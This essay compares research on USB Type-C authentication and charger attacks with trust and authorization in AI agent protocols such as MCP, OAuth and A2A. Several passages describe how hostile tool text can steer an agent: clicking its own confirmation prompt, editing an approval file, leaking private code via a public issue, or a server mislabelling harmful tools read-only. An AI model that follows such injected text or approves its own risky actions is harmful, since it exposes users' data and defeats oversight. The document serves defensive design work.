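1. Digest. The computer requests a short fingerprint, or digest, of each chain on the device. If it has already checked and stored a chain with that digest, it can skip the next step.
2. Certificate. The computer reads the full chain and checks the signatures in it.
3. Challenge. The computer sends a fresh random number of 32 bytes, and the device returns a response signed with its private key.

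The signature covers the random number, so replaying an old response fails. It also covers a hash of the certificate chain and a hash of the device's descriptors, the data that identifies a USB device as, for example, a keyboard or a storage drive. For chargers and other power products, the descriptor hash field contains only zeros, so the signature does not cover the voltages a charger is currently offering.

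The manufacturer decides what happens after the check. The Promoter Group presents this as a feature because manufacturers keep control of their products' security policies. Tian and colleagues criticize the specification because it mentions that a policy should cover products that haven't authenticated, but defines no language for writing one, no way to install it and no recommended default. In the formula for the handshake rule, USB Type-C Authentication supplies the handshake but leaves D and E unspecified.

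### What the protocol checker found

Tian and colleagues modelled revision 1.0 of the specification in ProVerif, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a stated property and, if it can't, looks for a sequence of messages that violates that property. ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect, so an attacker in the model can't forge a signature without the key.

In most models of this kind, the attacker controls the network. The researchers considered a USB cable mostly trustworthy and instead gave the attacker control of the device's firmware, its built-in software. They were thinking of BadUSB, a 2014 attack that rewrites the firmware of a device such as a flash drive so that it also registers as a keyboard and types commands.

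They encoded three goals:

- The attacker never learns the device's private key.
- If the computer accepts a device, that device has its original configuration, meaning the functions its manufacturer gave it.
- If the computer accepts a device, that device has used its own certificate chain and its own private key.

ProVerif confirmed that the key stays secret, which is unsurprising because no message ever carries it. The goals about configuration and identity both failed.

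Part of the trouble is the shortcut in the digest step. Certificate chains aren't secret, so a malicious device can compute the digest of a trusted product's chain and present it as its own. In the model, the computer finds the digest in its cache and treats the device as known. Unless the computer has also stored the trusted product's configuration and checks the device against it, the impostor can register as anything. A computer that always went on to the challenge would presumably catch the impostor, because it lacks the trusted product's key.

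The researchers then removed the cache, so that every device had to present its full chain, and ProVerif still found an attack. Malicious firmware can ignore the device's protected storage and sign with its own chain and key while reporting a configuration that includes an extra keyboard. However, the model assumes that the computer's check of the chain always succeeds, so an attacker targeting a real computer would also need a chain that the computer accepts, perhaps with a key extracted from another product.

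But Tian and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no stolen key. The firmware passes false descriptors to the device's genuine signing circuit, which signs them, so the computer receives false descriptors with a valid signature.

For the last run, the researchers assumed that the device accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer and that the original firmware contains nothing malicious. With the firmware guaranteed by means other than authentication, the attacker can no longer sit between the key and the cable, and ProVerif proves all three goals.

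A remote MCP server has the same weak point. Its key may be stored in well-protected hardware, but the server's program decides what to have signed, so an attacker who takes over the program can get valid signatures on whatever it serves. A client would also need evidence about which program is running. A processor can provide some by measuring the program at startup and signing the measurement, a technique called remote attestation. The client must still assume that the original program was trustworthy, which is reasonable for a webcam from a known manufacturer but is the main thing in doubt for a plugin from a stranger.

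The positive result is still useful to a company that writes its own tools, reviews the code and controls what runs on its servers, because such a company comes close to meeting the assumption. A signature can then provide roughly the guarantee that was proved between the company's agents and its tools.

### Identity without function

Some problems in the specification can be found without a protocol checker. A device's certificate gives its manufacturer, product number and serial number, and for power products, electrical characteristics such as peak current. It doesn't list the functions of a data device, so a computer that has authenticated a headset can't determine from the certificate whether the headset should include a keyboard. Some headsets do, for the volume buttons. Tian and colleagues suspect that the designers started with the problem of bad charging cables and extended the scheme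 to data devices later. One such cable, with its power and ground wires swapped, had destroyed a laptop and two test instruments.

A signed tool has the same gap if the signature identifies only the publisher. If the publisher also signed a statement of what the tool does and needs, for instance that it converts documents, needs one input file and needs no network, the host could refuse anything outside that statement.

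Either end of a power connection can challenge the other, but on a data connection only the computer can challenge the device. A phone plugged into an unfamiliar computer therefore cannot use this scheme to check the computer.

Kells, an older research prototype, is a USB drive that checks the host computer with the help of a security chip in that computer. If the check succeeds, the drive makes all its partitions available. Otherwise, it makes only a public one available. This is almost exactly the handshake rule, and the drive's owner sets the default limit by choosing which files go in the public partition. An online shop could treat unknown agents in much the same way. Kells requires modifications to both the drive and the computer, and somebody has to maintain a list of approved computers.

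The specification also has no means of revoking a certificate, and computers ignore expiry dates, so if a key leaks, every computer that accepted it will go on accepting it. The specification lists more than ten kinds of attack that a product's key storage should withstand, up to probing the chip directly, which Tian and colleagues consider unrealistic for a ten-dollar product. Revocation is easier for software peers, because a host with a network connection can check a list of withdrawn keys before each session.

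Old devices cause the worst difficulty because they can't take part in the exchange, and a converter can make a new device look like an old one. An organisation that blocked every device that doesn't authenticate would lose most of the devices it already owns, so few would do it. But if the computer gives old devices normal access, an attacker can skip the handshake, much as the POODLE attacker made it fail. People who run AI agents will be similarly tempted to give normal access to unsigned tools they already depend on.

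Tian and colleagues rated 14 kinds of defence against eight kinds of attack. They rated Type-C Authentication as a partial defence against one, the injection of harmful electrical signals, and as a limited means of detecting two others. By their rating, it neither defends against nor detects a device that masquerades as another kind of device, as in BadUSB.

Packet firewalls do best in the comparison, and they don't depend on identity. One, USBFILTER, lets an administrator write rules for a particular physical port, and a malicious device can't fake which port it is in. GoodUSB, another prototype, shows the user what a device claims to be and loads only the drivers that fit what the user expects. This prevents a flash drive from acting as a keyboard, whatever its firmware reports, but a malicious keyboard can still type malicious commands because the user has allowed it to type.

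### Still optional

In 2018 Tian and colleagues knew of only two commercial products that supported the protocol, a software package and a controller chip. In January 2019 USB-IF opened a certificate programme, run by DigiCert, and described the protocol as optional (USB-IF, 2019). The version of the specification in USB-IF's document library, *USB Authentication Specification Rev. 1.0 with ECN and Errata* (2019), dates from about the same time.

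USB Authentication still appears to be optional. USB-IF's trademark licence requirements, in a version that seems to date from January 2026, call for an authentication test only "if USB Authentication is supported". A charger without it can therefore carry the certified logo, and a phone can hardly insist on authentication that certified chargers need not support. Nobody seems to have published a count of the products that support it, so its use in 2025 and 2026 is hard to judge.

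*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a different standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model, to authenticate USB and internal devices while a computer starts up. In emulation, the checks added 13% to the instructions that the startup firmware executed and 8% to its processor cycles. Overhead of this size is unlikely to be what prevents wider use of authentication.

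Public chargers for electric cars are a comparable case, though they use other protocols. *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes from German data that most chargers in the field lack even basic authentication or encryption. Operators who had added encryption seem to have done so to offer "plug and charge", which requires it. This is mildly encouraging for the handshake rule, because if private files are available only to verified tools, developers who want those files have a reason to support verification. USB never gave charger makers such a reason.

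### BadPower and firmware that ignores the agreement

On 16 July 2020, Tencent Xuanwu Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published BadPower, an attack that takes over some fast chargers and makes them put out enough voltage to burn out the connected device. According to SC Magazine, the lab tested 35 of about 234 models on the market. At least 18 of them, from eight brands, were vulnerable, and an attacker could reach 11 of them through an ordinary device such as a phone. The lab chose the 35 models itself, so the proportion may not hold for the whole market.

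The weakness was in access to the charger's firmware, outside the power negotiation. A Chinese-language account, *騰訊安全玄武實驗室發現安全問題「BadPower」,透過快充對設備進行物理攻擊*, explains that some manufacturers had provided a way to read and rewrite the firmware through the charging port, but had either left out the check on who was rewriting it or implemented the check incorrectly. Altered firmware can make a charger supply up to 20 V to a device that has negotiated nothing and should get 5 V. It can also make the charger send false messages. The fan site xiaomi-miui.gr, a weak source, gives the plausible example of a charger that reports 5 V to a phone while supplying 20 V.

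Malware on a phone can rewrite the firmware of the charger that the phone is plugged into, and the charger can then damage the next device. A charger that was safe when its owner bought it may therefore be dangerous after charging somebody else's phone, and a certificate on the charger wouldn't show the change. The lab advised people not to lend their chargers to strangers, but a hosted MCP server routinely serves strangers. If one client finds a way to alter the server's program, every other client is then connected to a different program from the one its user approved.

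The overvoltage permanently damaged the chips in most devices, and in rare cases the attack could start a fire, but a few devices with good overload protection were unharmed. Devices that take only 5 V rely most on the default limit, but they usually have weaker protection than devices that support fast charging. For that reason, the lab advised against using a fast charger with them.

Manufacturers could repair most of the vulnerable chargers by updating their firmware. Removing the update channel would have prevented both the attack and the repair, so it makes more sense to check who is using it. SoS-VO's *BadPower* likewise advises manufacturers to prevent unauthorised changes to the firmware.

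These results show that an agreement does little to constrain a peer whose software has changed. They don't give a failure rate for software tools, because hosted servers and chargers have quite different defences.

### Bugs in the negotiation code

An attacker may not need an unprotected update channel if the code that handles Power Delivery messages has a suitable bug. In *Fuzz The Power* (2023), Kim, Kim and colleagues looked for such bugs by fuzzing, which means sending a product large numbers of malformed or unexpected messages and watching for failures. Their program, FuzzPD, needs only a USB-C connection, not the product's code, which manufacturers tend to keep secret.

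Random messages alone would not get past the start of a negotiation. The researchers therefore worked through the specification by hand to identify the states a negotiation can be in, for both the power supplier and the receiver. FuzzPD can bring a product to a particular state and then send a message that doesn't belong there.

Kim and colleagues tested 24 products (12 mobile devices, seven hubs and five chargers) and found 15 distinct bugs, nine of which the manufacturers confirmed. They say that bugs in the firmware of such products can lead to overcharging or let an attacker replace the firmware, which would recreate the BadPower problem in another way.

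FuzzPD also found seven more bugs than USB-IF's compliance suite and covered roughly twice as much of the code. Passing a compliance suite mainly shows that a product works with other well-behaved products, so the certified logo is poor evidence of how it handles a hostile one. ProVerif would also have missed these bugs, because it analyses the protocol as designed, on the assumption that each side implements it correctly.

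An agent's host has to read a server's messages before it can decide whether to trust the server. Computers are in the same position with USB devices, and Tian and colleagues cite driver flaws that an attacker could exploit as soon as the device was plugged in, while the computer was still identifying it. Developers can reduce the danger of a similar flaw in an MCP client by fuzzing the client and by running the code that reads messages in a separate process with few permissions.

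FuzzPD could detect out-of-place messages because its makers had a list of the proper ones. The language model reads tool descriptions just as early, but it is harder to test this way because no specification defines a malformed description, and a description that tries to redirect the agent may be well-formed English.

### ChoiceJacking and the charger that gives its own consent

A malicious charger can also target the phone's data without tampering with the voltage. Researchers demonstrated this attack, which became known as juice jacking, with a public charging station in 2011. Apple and Google responded by requiring users to approve a prompt before a newly connected computer could read their files.

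Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues (2025) found in *ChoiceJacking* that the charger could answer the prompt. The defence depended on a USB peer being unable to supply input, such as key presses, while setting up a data connection. The USB specification rules out doing both at once, but actual phones let it happen in several ways. According to heise online's *ChoiceJacking*, iOS and Android stopped a newly connected device from reading data but still accepted input from it. A charger containing a fake input device could therefore press the button meant for the user.

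The attack obtained files from every device tested. There were 11 devices, according to Communications of the ACM, from eight manufacturers, including the six largest by market share. For two of the manufacturers, the attack worked even on locked devices. The others had to be unlocked, but people who use their phones while charging them unlock them anyway. heise online reports that the prompt stayed on the screen for 0.07 seconds in tests.

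Neither permission would have been enough alone, because a keyboard can't copy files and a computer without an input device can't press a button on the phone. The designers had judged keyboard input on its own and found it harmless. Setting a default limit for one tool without considering the others in the session is the same mistake.

Apple's fix, in iOS 18.4, requires the user to enter a PIN or pass a biometric check before a USB device can transfer data. A fake keyboard can press a button but can't supply the PIN. Authentication had already seemed to help on an iPad Pro, where CyberInsider reports that the attack could extract photos but couldn't run code, because running code required it.

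Android's fixes arrived less evenly. Kaspersky's *Data theft during smartphone charging* reports that Android 15 added the same authentication step, but that Samsung phones with the One UI 7 interface didn't require it even after the update. *Watch Your Phone*, Draschbacher and Maar's 2025 conference slides, lists one of the methods as only partly patched on Android and another as still awaiting a patch. All but one of the manufacturers acknowledged the findings. Draschbacher told heise online that the response was probably slow because the fault lies in how phones trust USB devices, not in a single programming error. Changing how phones trust these devices makes them less convenient to use.

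Kaspersky knew of no publicly documented attack of this kind outside the laboratory, so travellers needn't worry much. Agent developers have more reason to worry, because they can easily build the same fault by accident. Suppose a host displays a confirmation prompt before a tool does anything risky, and the agent can also operate the mouse and keyboard. Text from a malicious tool may then lead the agent to click the confirmation. A host that records approvals in a settings file has the same problem if the agent can edit the file.

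An approval can be trusted only if it arrives through a channel that neither the tool nor the agent can write to. A fingerprint or a PIN entered on a separate device would qualify. This shows that the owner approved the action, though they may not have read what it was.

### An overvoltage cut-off for tools

Travellers who don't want to rely on a prompt can buy a data blocker, an adapter that passes power and leaves the data wires unconnected. The charger then can't act as a keyboard or request files, whatever is inside it. The adapter also blocks the signals that Quick Charge needs, so the phone may charge more slowly.

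An overvoltage cut-off inside the phone is just as independent of the charger. The circuit measures the incoming voltage and disconnects the supply if the voltage rises above a set level, regardless of who built the charger, what the charger agreed to or whether anyone has since rewritten its firmware. This works because the phone can measure the voltage directly and its designers know how much the components can withstand. The circuit must also disconnect the supply before the components fail.

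To do the same with a tool, the host has to find something it can measure for itself, with a known safe level, at a point where it can still intervene. How well that goes depends on the tool:

| What the tool or agent might do | What the receiving side can measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A document converter on the user's computer opens other files | Each file the converter tries to open | The operating system refuses all but the one document |
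| The converter sends the document to its author | Each network connection | The operating system refuses them all |
| A currency tool returns instructions to the model instead of an exchange rate | The form of the reply | The host discards anything that isn't a number |
| A customer's agent requests refunds that the customer never asked for | The amount and the day's total | The shop's payment system stops at a fixed sum |
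| A remote summarising service keeps a copy of a contract | Nothing, once it has the text | None |

The host can intervene only before the contract goes to the remote summariser. A company that can't accept this has to run the summariser on its own machines or do without it.

The summariser's output is also hard to check. A currency tool's proper output is narrow, so the host can discard everything else, much as a phone rejects 20 V. But a summary has to be free text, and no measurement reliably separates an honest summary from one that contains an instruction to the agent. Showing the summary only to the user avoids the problem, but then the agent can't use it.

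A cut-off also fails to catch misuse that stays within the limit. For example, the currency tool can return a rate that is wrong by 2%. The host could catch a large error by comparing the rate with yesterday's, but a small one would pass. Similarly, GoodUSB lets a malicious keyboard send keystrokes.

Verified peers need cut-offs as well. A laptop that has agreed on 20 V still needs protection against 48 V, so its designers set the cut-off higher than they would for a 5 V device. Similarly, the shop in the table could refuse all refund requests from an unknown agent but allow refunds of up to 200 dollars a day to an agent that has proved which customer it acts for. If somebody hijacks the verified agent, the shop loses at most 200 dollars a day through that account.

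## What agent protocols verify about a tool or an agent

A shop can give a higher refund limit to an agent that proves which customer it acts for, but only if the agent and the shop share a protocol that carries the proof. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes an optional way to do this, but MCP offers much less to a user who wants proof about a tool.

### The opening exchange that MCP dropped

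Until July 2026, an MCP connection opened with a handshake of three messages. The client sent an "initialize" request, the server replied with details of its own, and the client confirmed that it was ready. A shortened request from an invented client would look like this:

```
{"method": "initialize",
 "params": {
   "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
   "clientInfo": {"name": "trip-planner", "version": "2.3"},
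   "capabilities": {"elicitation": {}}}}
```

The server can rely on some of these fields more than others. A client gains nothing by giving a false protocol version, because the server would then misread its later messages. The capabilities state what the client will do. This client declares elicitation, so the server may ask the client's user a question. The server can tell whether an answer comes back, but not whether a person gave it. The name doesn't prove which program is connecting, since any program can call itself trip-planner.

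The server's reply contained the same kinds of information. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of May 2026, the server in the old design also issued a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. The ID let the server match requests to a continuing conversation without identifying who was at the other end.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes client and server names as self-reported and unverified. The names are meant for display, logging and debugging, and the specification advises developers not to rely on them for security decisions.

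The maintainers removed the exchange in the revision of 28 July 2026. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks them. But according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, both sides only "SHOULD" identify themselves, which in standards language means they may omit their names if they have a good reason. A client can request a server's capabilities in advance but doesn't have to, so a server's first contact with an agent may be a request to run a tool.

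The reasons for the change were practical. A busy service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, only the copy that had handled the handshake had a record of the client under the old design. Operators had to route each client back to the same copy, and if that copy crashed, the client had to start again. Alexander (2026) adds, in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, that after more than a year different client programs still defined a session differently. Removing the handshake reduced security little, because it had never verified anything.

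The maintainers also considered an optional handshake. They rejected it because developers would then have to write and test two sets of code for every client and server. The handshake rule has the same drawback, since a host that follows it needs one path for peers that pass and another for peers that don't. Attackers will look for mistakes in whichever path gets less use.

Some of that overhead remains during the changeover, since a new client falls back to the old handshake when it connects to an old server. Unlike the browsers that the POODLE attack exploited, an MCP client doesn't accept weaker protection when it falls back, provided that the server requires the same login with either handshake.

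### Checking every request

The handshake rule, as stated so far, checks a peer once and grants it privilege afterwards. Checking each request is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. If a customer withdraws an agent's permission at noon, a server that checks every request can refuse the next one. A server that checked only at the start might go on serving the agent until it disconnects. (Some credentials stay valid until they expire, so "the next one" may be a few minutes optimistic.)

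Because it has no handshake, the Model Context Protocol proposal requires servers to authenticate and authorize every request independently. If a server used to check logins only during the handshake, and its developers delete that code without adding the check elsewhere, the server will let everyone in.

Repetition doesn't strengthen weak evidence, though. A client that sends the name "trip-planner" in a thousand requests has given no more proof of its identity than it did in the first. A stolen credential also passes the check every time.

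The July revision also makes it harder to detect changes to a tool after it has been approved. A server can now tell clients how long they can reuse its list of tools before requesting it again. A host that checks hashes to catch changes may therefore compare the old definition with its own stored copy of it and find no difference. The host has to fetch the definition again before a sensitive call or accept that it may miss a change. The revision helps a little by recommending that servers list tools in a consistent order, so that a hash of the whole list doesn't change when only the order does.

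Requests over HTTP must now also include the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, a gateway, a program through which a company routes its traffic, can use that header to authorize requests. A company could have its gateway refuse every tool that isn't on a list. A default limit must be outside the control of both the agent and the tool, as the gateway is. However, the gateway can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if the tool's name stays the same.

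Without sessions, a server needs another way to keep track of what an agent is doing. An online shop's server might create a basket and return its ID, which the agent sends each time it adds an item. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker could obtain or guess such an ID. The server should store each basket under the identity of the logged-in user and refuse the ID from anybody else.

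A shop that accepts agents without a login can't do this, because it has only the basket's ID. In that case, the Model Context Protocol tools page recommends IDs that are too random to guess and that expire after a limited time. This is a fairly good default limit for an unknown agent. The agent can do something useful, other agents are unlikely to find its basket, and nothing of value is lost when the basket expires.

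### What a login proves

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over HTTP should use OAuth, and the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token, the credential that OAuth issues. The server refuses it and replies with an address where the client can find out how to log in. It should also list the permissions required, called scopes, such as "files:read".
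2. The client follows that address to an authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens. The MCP server's operator may run it or use somebody else's.
3. The client opens the authorization server's login page in the user's browser. The request identifies the client, the scopes and the MCP server for which the client wants a token.
4. The user logs in and approves, and the authorization server sends a code back to the client through the browser.
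5. The client exchanges the code for a token. To do so, it must supply a secret that it made up before step 3, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

Parts of this procedure fail safely. If an authorization server doesn't support the secret in step 5, the client must stop. The defence against one kind of attack doesn't yet fail safely. An attacker who runs one authorization server may try to make a client send it a code that an honest authorization server issued. To prevent this, the honest server can include its name in its reply, and the client compares it with the name it expects. But if the reply has no name, and the expected server hasn't advertised that it will include one, the client proceeds. The maintainers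 expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision. Until then, the protection depends on the honest server having adopted it, just as the browser's retry mark helped against POODLE only if both sides used it.

A completed login says something different about each party:

| Party | What the login shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User | Somebody with access to the account approved these scopes | Whether the user wants what the agent is doing now |
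| Client | A published document at a web address describes it | Whether a program on the user's computer is the one described |
| MCP server | It is at the address for which the client requested the token | Who runs it, and what software it runs |
| Tool | Nothing | Whether it does what its description promises |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has to let in clients that are new to a server. Its *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that a client use a web address as its ID. The authorization server fetches a document from that address and checks that it contains the same ID and lists the address where the client should receive its authorization code. This works well for a client that runs on a company's website, because the code still goes to the company if an impostor copies the ID.

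A desktop program usually receives its authorization code at "localhost", the computer it runs on, where any other program on that computer can also listen. An impostor can use a well-known program's ID and collect the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the published document cannot prevent this by itself, and recommends that authorization servers show an extra warning. The older method, which let any client register itself automatically, is being phased out.

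Scopes come closer to the levels of a charging agreement. An agent might start with permission to read files. If it later tries to change one, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask for a new token. The client should request its old scopes together with the new one, so it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. As a result, an agent that needed write access once tends to keep it.

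The last row of the table matters most for an unknown tool. An attacker who offers a document converter can run a correctly working authorization server for it. The user logs in, the client receives a valid token for the converter, and the converter receives the confidential contract. OAuth was designed to let data owners control who can access their data. In MCP, it protects the resources behind the server from clients but does very little to protect the client from the server. A tool that runs on the user's computer doesn't use this login and takes any credentials it needs from its settings.

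The login procedure also gives a malicious server new ways to attack the client. The server chooses the addresses that the client looks up in steps 1 and 2. If the client runs inside a company's network, the server can direct it to an internal administration page, or to the address where a cloud provider gives its machines credentials. The login address in step 3 may contain a script or a command, which runs if the client opens the address carelessly. *Security Best Practices* requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for the login and never to open them through a command shell. Clients that run on a server should also block addresses on private networks. The client has to take these precautions before it has verified anything about the server.

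### How a deputy becomes confused

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that somebody else tricks into using it for them. Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a version in which every login is genuine. Suppose a company runs an MCP server that connects agents to a separate calendar service. The calendar service knows the MCP server by one fixed ID, whichever agent the server is working for. The attack has four steps:

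1. A user connects an honest agent. The calendar service asks for consent, the user agrees, and the service leaves a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask about the MCP server again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives the attacker's own website as the place to send codes, and sends the user a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The user clicks. The calendar service sees the MCP server's familiar ID and its own cookie, and skips the consent page.
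4. The MCP server sends a code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the calendar as if they were the user.

The calendar service identified the MCP server correctly, and the browser was the user's. But the user had agreed to let the server act for only one agent, and nobody asked the user about the other. To prevent this, the MCP server must show its own consent page before it sends anyone to the calendar service. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code, and the server must store the user's answer separately for each client.

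A related mistake is for the MCP server to pass the client's token unchanged to the calendar service. The service may rely on the MCP server to check the token, so that neither checks it, and the service's logs will show the request as coming from the wrong party. MCP forbids this and requires the server to reject tokens meant for other services and to obtain a separate token for the calendar service.

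These precautions don't help when the deputy is the agent itself. In the GitHub case that Willison described, text in a public issue could lead an agent to copy private code into public view. The agent had a valid token for the right server with the right scopes, and the request came from the user's agent. OAuth has no step that checks whether a stranger's text prompted the request.

### Tool annotations and their defaults

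Since OAuth proves nothing about a tool's behaviour, MCP leaves that subject to the tool's own labels, called annotations. The Model Context Protocol maintainers introduced them in March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
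| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something, and not just add to it? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | Yes | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

A client should assume that a tool without annotations changes data, may destroy some of it, can't safely be run twice and reaches outside systems.

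The maintainers disagreed about whether annotations were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and telling clients to distrust hints by default. A client with some information about a server can then choose how far to rely on that server's hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, supports Hosmer's view that clients should never use an untrusted server's annotations to decide how to use a tool.

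A client can safely accept cautious labels from anybody, because only labels that relax a precaution require trust. If a client believes a stranger's tool is destructive, it shows a warning that may be unnecessary, but if it believes the tool is read-only, it skips a confirmation that may have been needed.

MCP's rule for tools is nearly the same as the handshake rule. A client treats a tool cautiously by default, and labels from a trusted server can relax that treatment. But MCP doesn't define how a server becomes trusted, which the handshake was supposed to settle. The default also doesn't restrict the tool itself, so a tool that the client assumes might delete files can still delete them. In practice, the client shows the user a dialog box and waits for a click.

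### Installation as the test of trust

The maintainers report that most clients trust every installed server equally. ChatGPT's developer mode is one example. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats any tool without a read-only label as one that can change data, and by default asks the user before running it. This correctly applies the default in the table. However, ChatGPT also accepts the read-only label, apparently from any server the developer has added, so a malicious server can avoid the confirmation request by labelling a harmful tool read-only. OpenAI does warn that the mode is dangerous and that some servers try to steal information.

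*The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The setting treats unlabeled tools as able to write, and a destructive label overrides a read-only one, so a tool with both still needs approval. That rule would catch careless labeling, but a dishonest developer would leave out the destructive label. The requirement that users approve every call that can change something, rather than approve a tool once for the whole session, is more useful. MCP's login rules now also favor repeated checks.

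A user who installs a server wants what it offers, but may have clicked the first search result without checking who wrote it. Some companies know much more about a server because they wrote it and run it behind their own login. The maintainers suggest that clients could give such a server's labels more weight than those of a random download. They call this a design opportunity, and few clients do it.

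Installing a server on the user's own computer gives it the same privileges as the client, so it can read or delete files as soon as it starts, before the agent has called a tool and regardless of any annotations. If a client lets users install such a server with one click, *Security Best Practices* requires the client to show the exact command in full and ask for approval before running it. The guide also recommends ("SHOULD"), but does not require, that clients limit the server by default by running it in a sandbox with very few permissions and letting the user add more.

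Developers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) products want different things from annotations. Those building autonomous agents tend to find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want many more labels than the existing four. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and for sensitive data. A client could use such labels to detect when a session combines private data with a way to send it out, the combination behind the lethal trifecta. The MCP group reviewing these proposals can recommend changes but can't adopt them.

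The maintainers ask whether each new proposal is a hint or a contract. If a label is useful only when it is true, they would rather have something enforce it, such as the authorization system or the tool's runtime environment. By that test, the read-only label is a contract when a client relies on it to skip confirmations. A sandbox that prevented the tool from writing would make the label true, but the client would hardly need the label.

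### A service that meets an unknown agent

MCP works better in the other direction, when a server limits what an agent can access, because the server decides what to return. The Model Context Protocol tools page allows a server to vary its tool list according to the request's authorization. A shop's server could show only the catalogue search to an agent without a token. An agent with a customer's token would also see the order history, and with a further scope it could request a refund. OpenAI's documentation describes a compatible arrangement, in which ChatGPT reads the tool list without a login and each tool specifies whether it needs one.

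A server built this way follows the handshake rule quite closely, because it enforces the limit itself regardless of how the agent describes itself. None of this is required, and a server that skips authorization gives every caller access to everything it offers.

Most websites have no MCP server, so an agent visits them as a browser would. Web Bot Auth lets agents sign the requests they send to these sites. Meunier and Major (2026) proposed a version of it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. By September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, had adopted the proposal as *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), which is still a draft.

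The operator of an agent publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and adds a Signature-Agent header that gives the location of the public key. The receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request. It doesn't identify the user, since one operator may sign for millions of them, so a shop also needs a login to determine whose order history to show. The signature is more useful for deciding whom to contact, slow down or block when an agent misbehaves.

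Each site decides what an unsigned agent may do. A site can't easily restrict the agent much more than an anonymous person, because the agent can pose as one by sending the same data an ordinary browser sends. Blocking every unsigned agent that identifies itself mostly encourages agents to stop identifying themselves. For public pages, the sensible default is probably to give unsigned agents the same access as any visitor, with a limit on the number of requests.

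MCP clients could sign their requests in the same way, because remote MCP also runs over HTTP. They would need to sign a hash of the body as well as the headers, because the tool's name now appears in a header but its arguments are in the body. If the signature covered only the headers, someone who could alter the request in transit could change a refund of 20 dollars to 2,000, and the signature would still be valid. The Logjam attack used a gap of this kind.

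Agents can also hand tasks to one another through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. An agent that accepts tasks publishes an Agent Card, a document that lists its skills and the kinds of login it accepts. If the publisher signs the card, readers can detect any later changes. The signature shows who vouches for the card's text but, like the signature on a tool description, shows little about how the agent will behave. The agent that sends the task has to identify itself separately, usually through an ordinary login such as OAuth. If it can't, it can still read the public card, and the operator decides whether it may do anything else. A2A also applies the handshake rule to information by letting the operator reserve a more detailed card for callers who have logged in.

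In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper for a project on how organisations that deploy agents can identify and authorize them with existing standards such as OAuth. NIST uses such papers to gather comments, so this one sets no default limit for an agent that nobody can identify.

A few companies have proposed schemes that include a category for unidentified peers. Capiscio, a vendor of identity products for agents, suggests five trust levels for MCP servers. A server at level 0 creates and signs its own identity, while an outside authority issues the identity at levels 1 to 4. A server that offers no cryptographic identity falls into a separate class, "unverified origin". Capiscio reasons that an encrypted connection to a web address identifies the address, not whoever operates the server behind it. The levels would help users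 only to the extent that the authority checks something they care about.

### Closed and open networks

Identity is much easier to verify inside one organisation. A company that runs all the agents on its network can issue each one a certificate and make every internal service require it. The agent and the service then each prove that they hold their keys before they exchange anything else. Services can refuse any agent without a certificate because the company doesn't need to accept honest agents from outside. In the earlier example with 1,000 tools, much of the loss came from honest tools that couldn't complete the handshake. Inside its own network, the company can fix that problem by issuing another certificate.

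A name is also more useful inside the company. If an agent proves that it is the payroll assistant, the payroll system can look up which team runs it and what it is for. If the team shuts the agent down, the company can revoke its certificate within minutes. These are close to the conditions under which Tian and colleagues could prove that USB authentication works.

An online shop has none of this. It may receive a valid signature from an operator it has never heard of, and it loses sales if it refuses everyone new. A stable key does let the shop keep a record of each operator. The shop can then set a higher limit for an operator whose agents have placed orders for a year without trouble than for one that appeared yesterday. But an operator with a bad record can start again with a new key, so the limit for newcomers has to be low enough that this isn't worth doing.

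A certificate doesn't stop the payroll assistant from following an instruction hidden in an expense claim. So even in a closed network, the company has to decide how much money the assistant can move without a person's approval.

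## Measurements of authentication on deployed tool servers

A company can require a certificate from every agent on its own network, but on the open internet each operator decides whether a server requires a login, because MCP makes authorization optional. In internet scans by several research groups, the share of servers that let anybody in ranged from 9% to 100%, so it matters how each group found its servers.

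### Servers that ask for nothing

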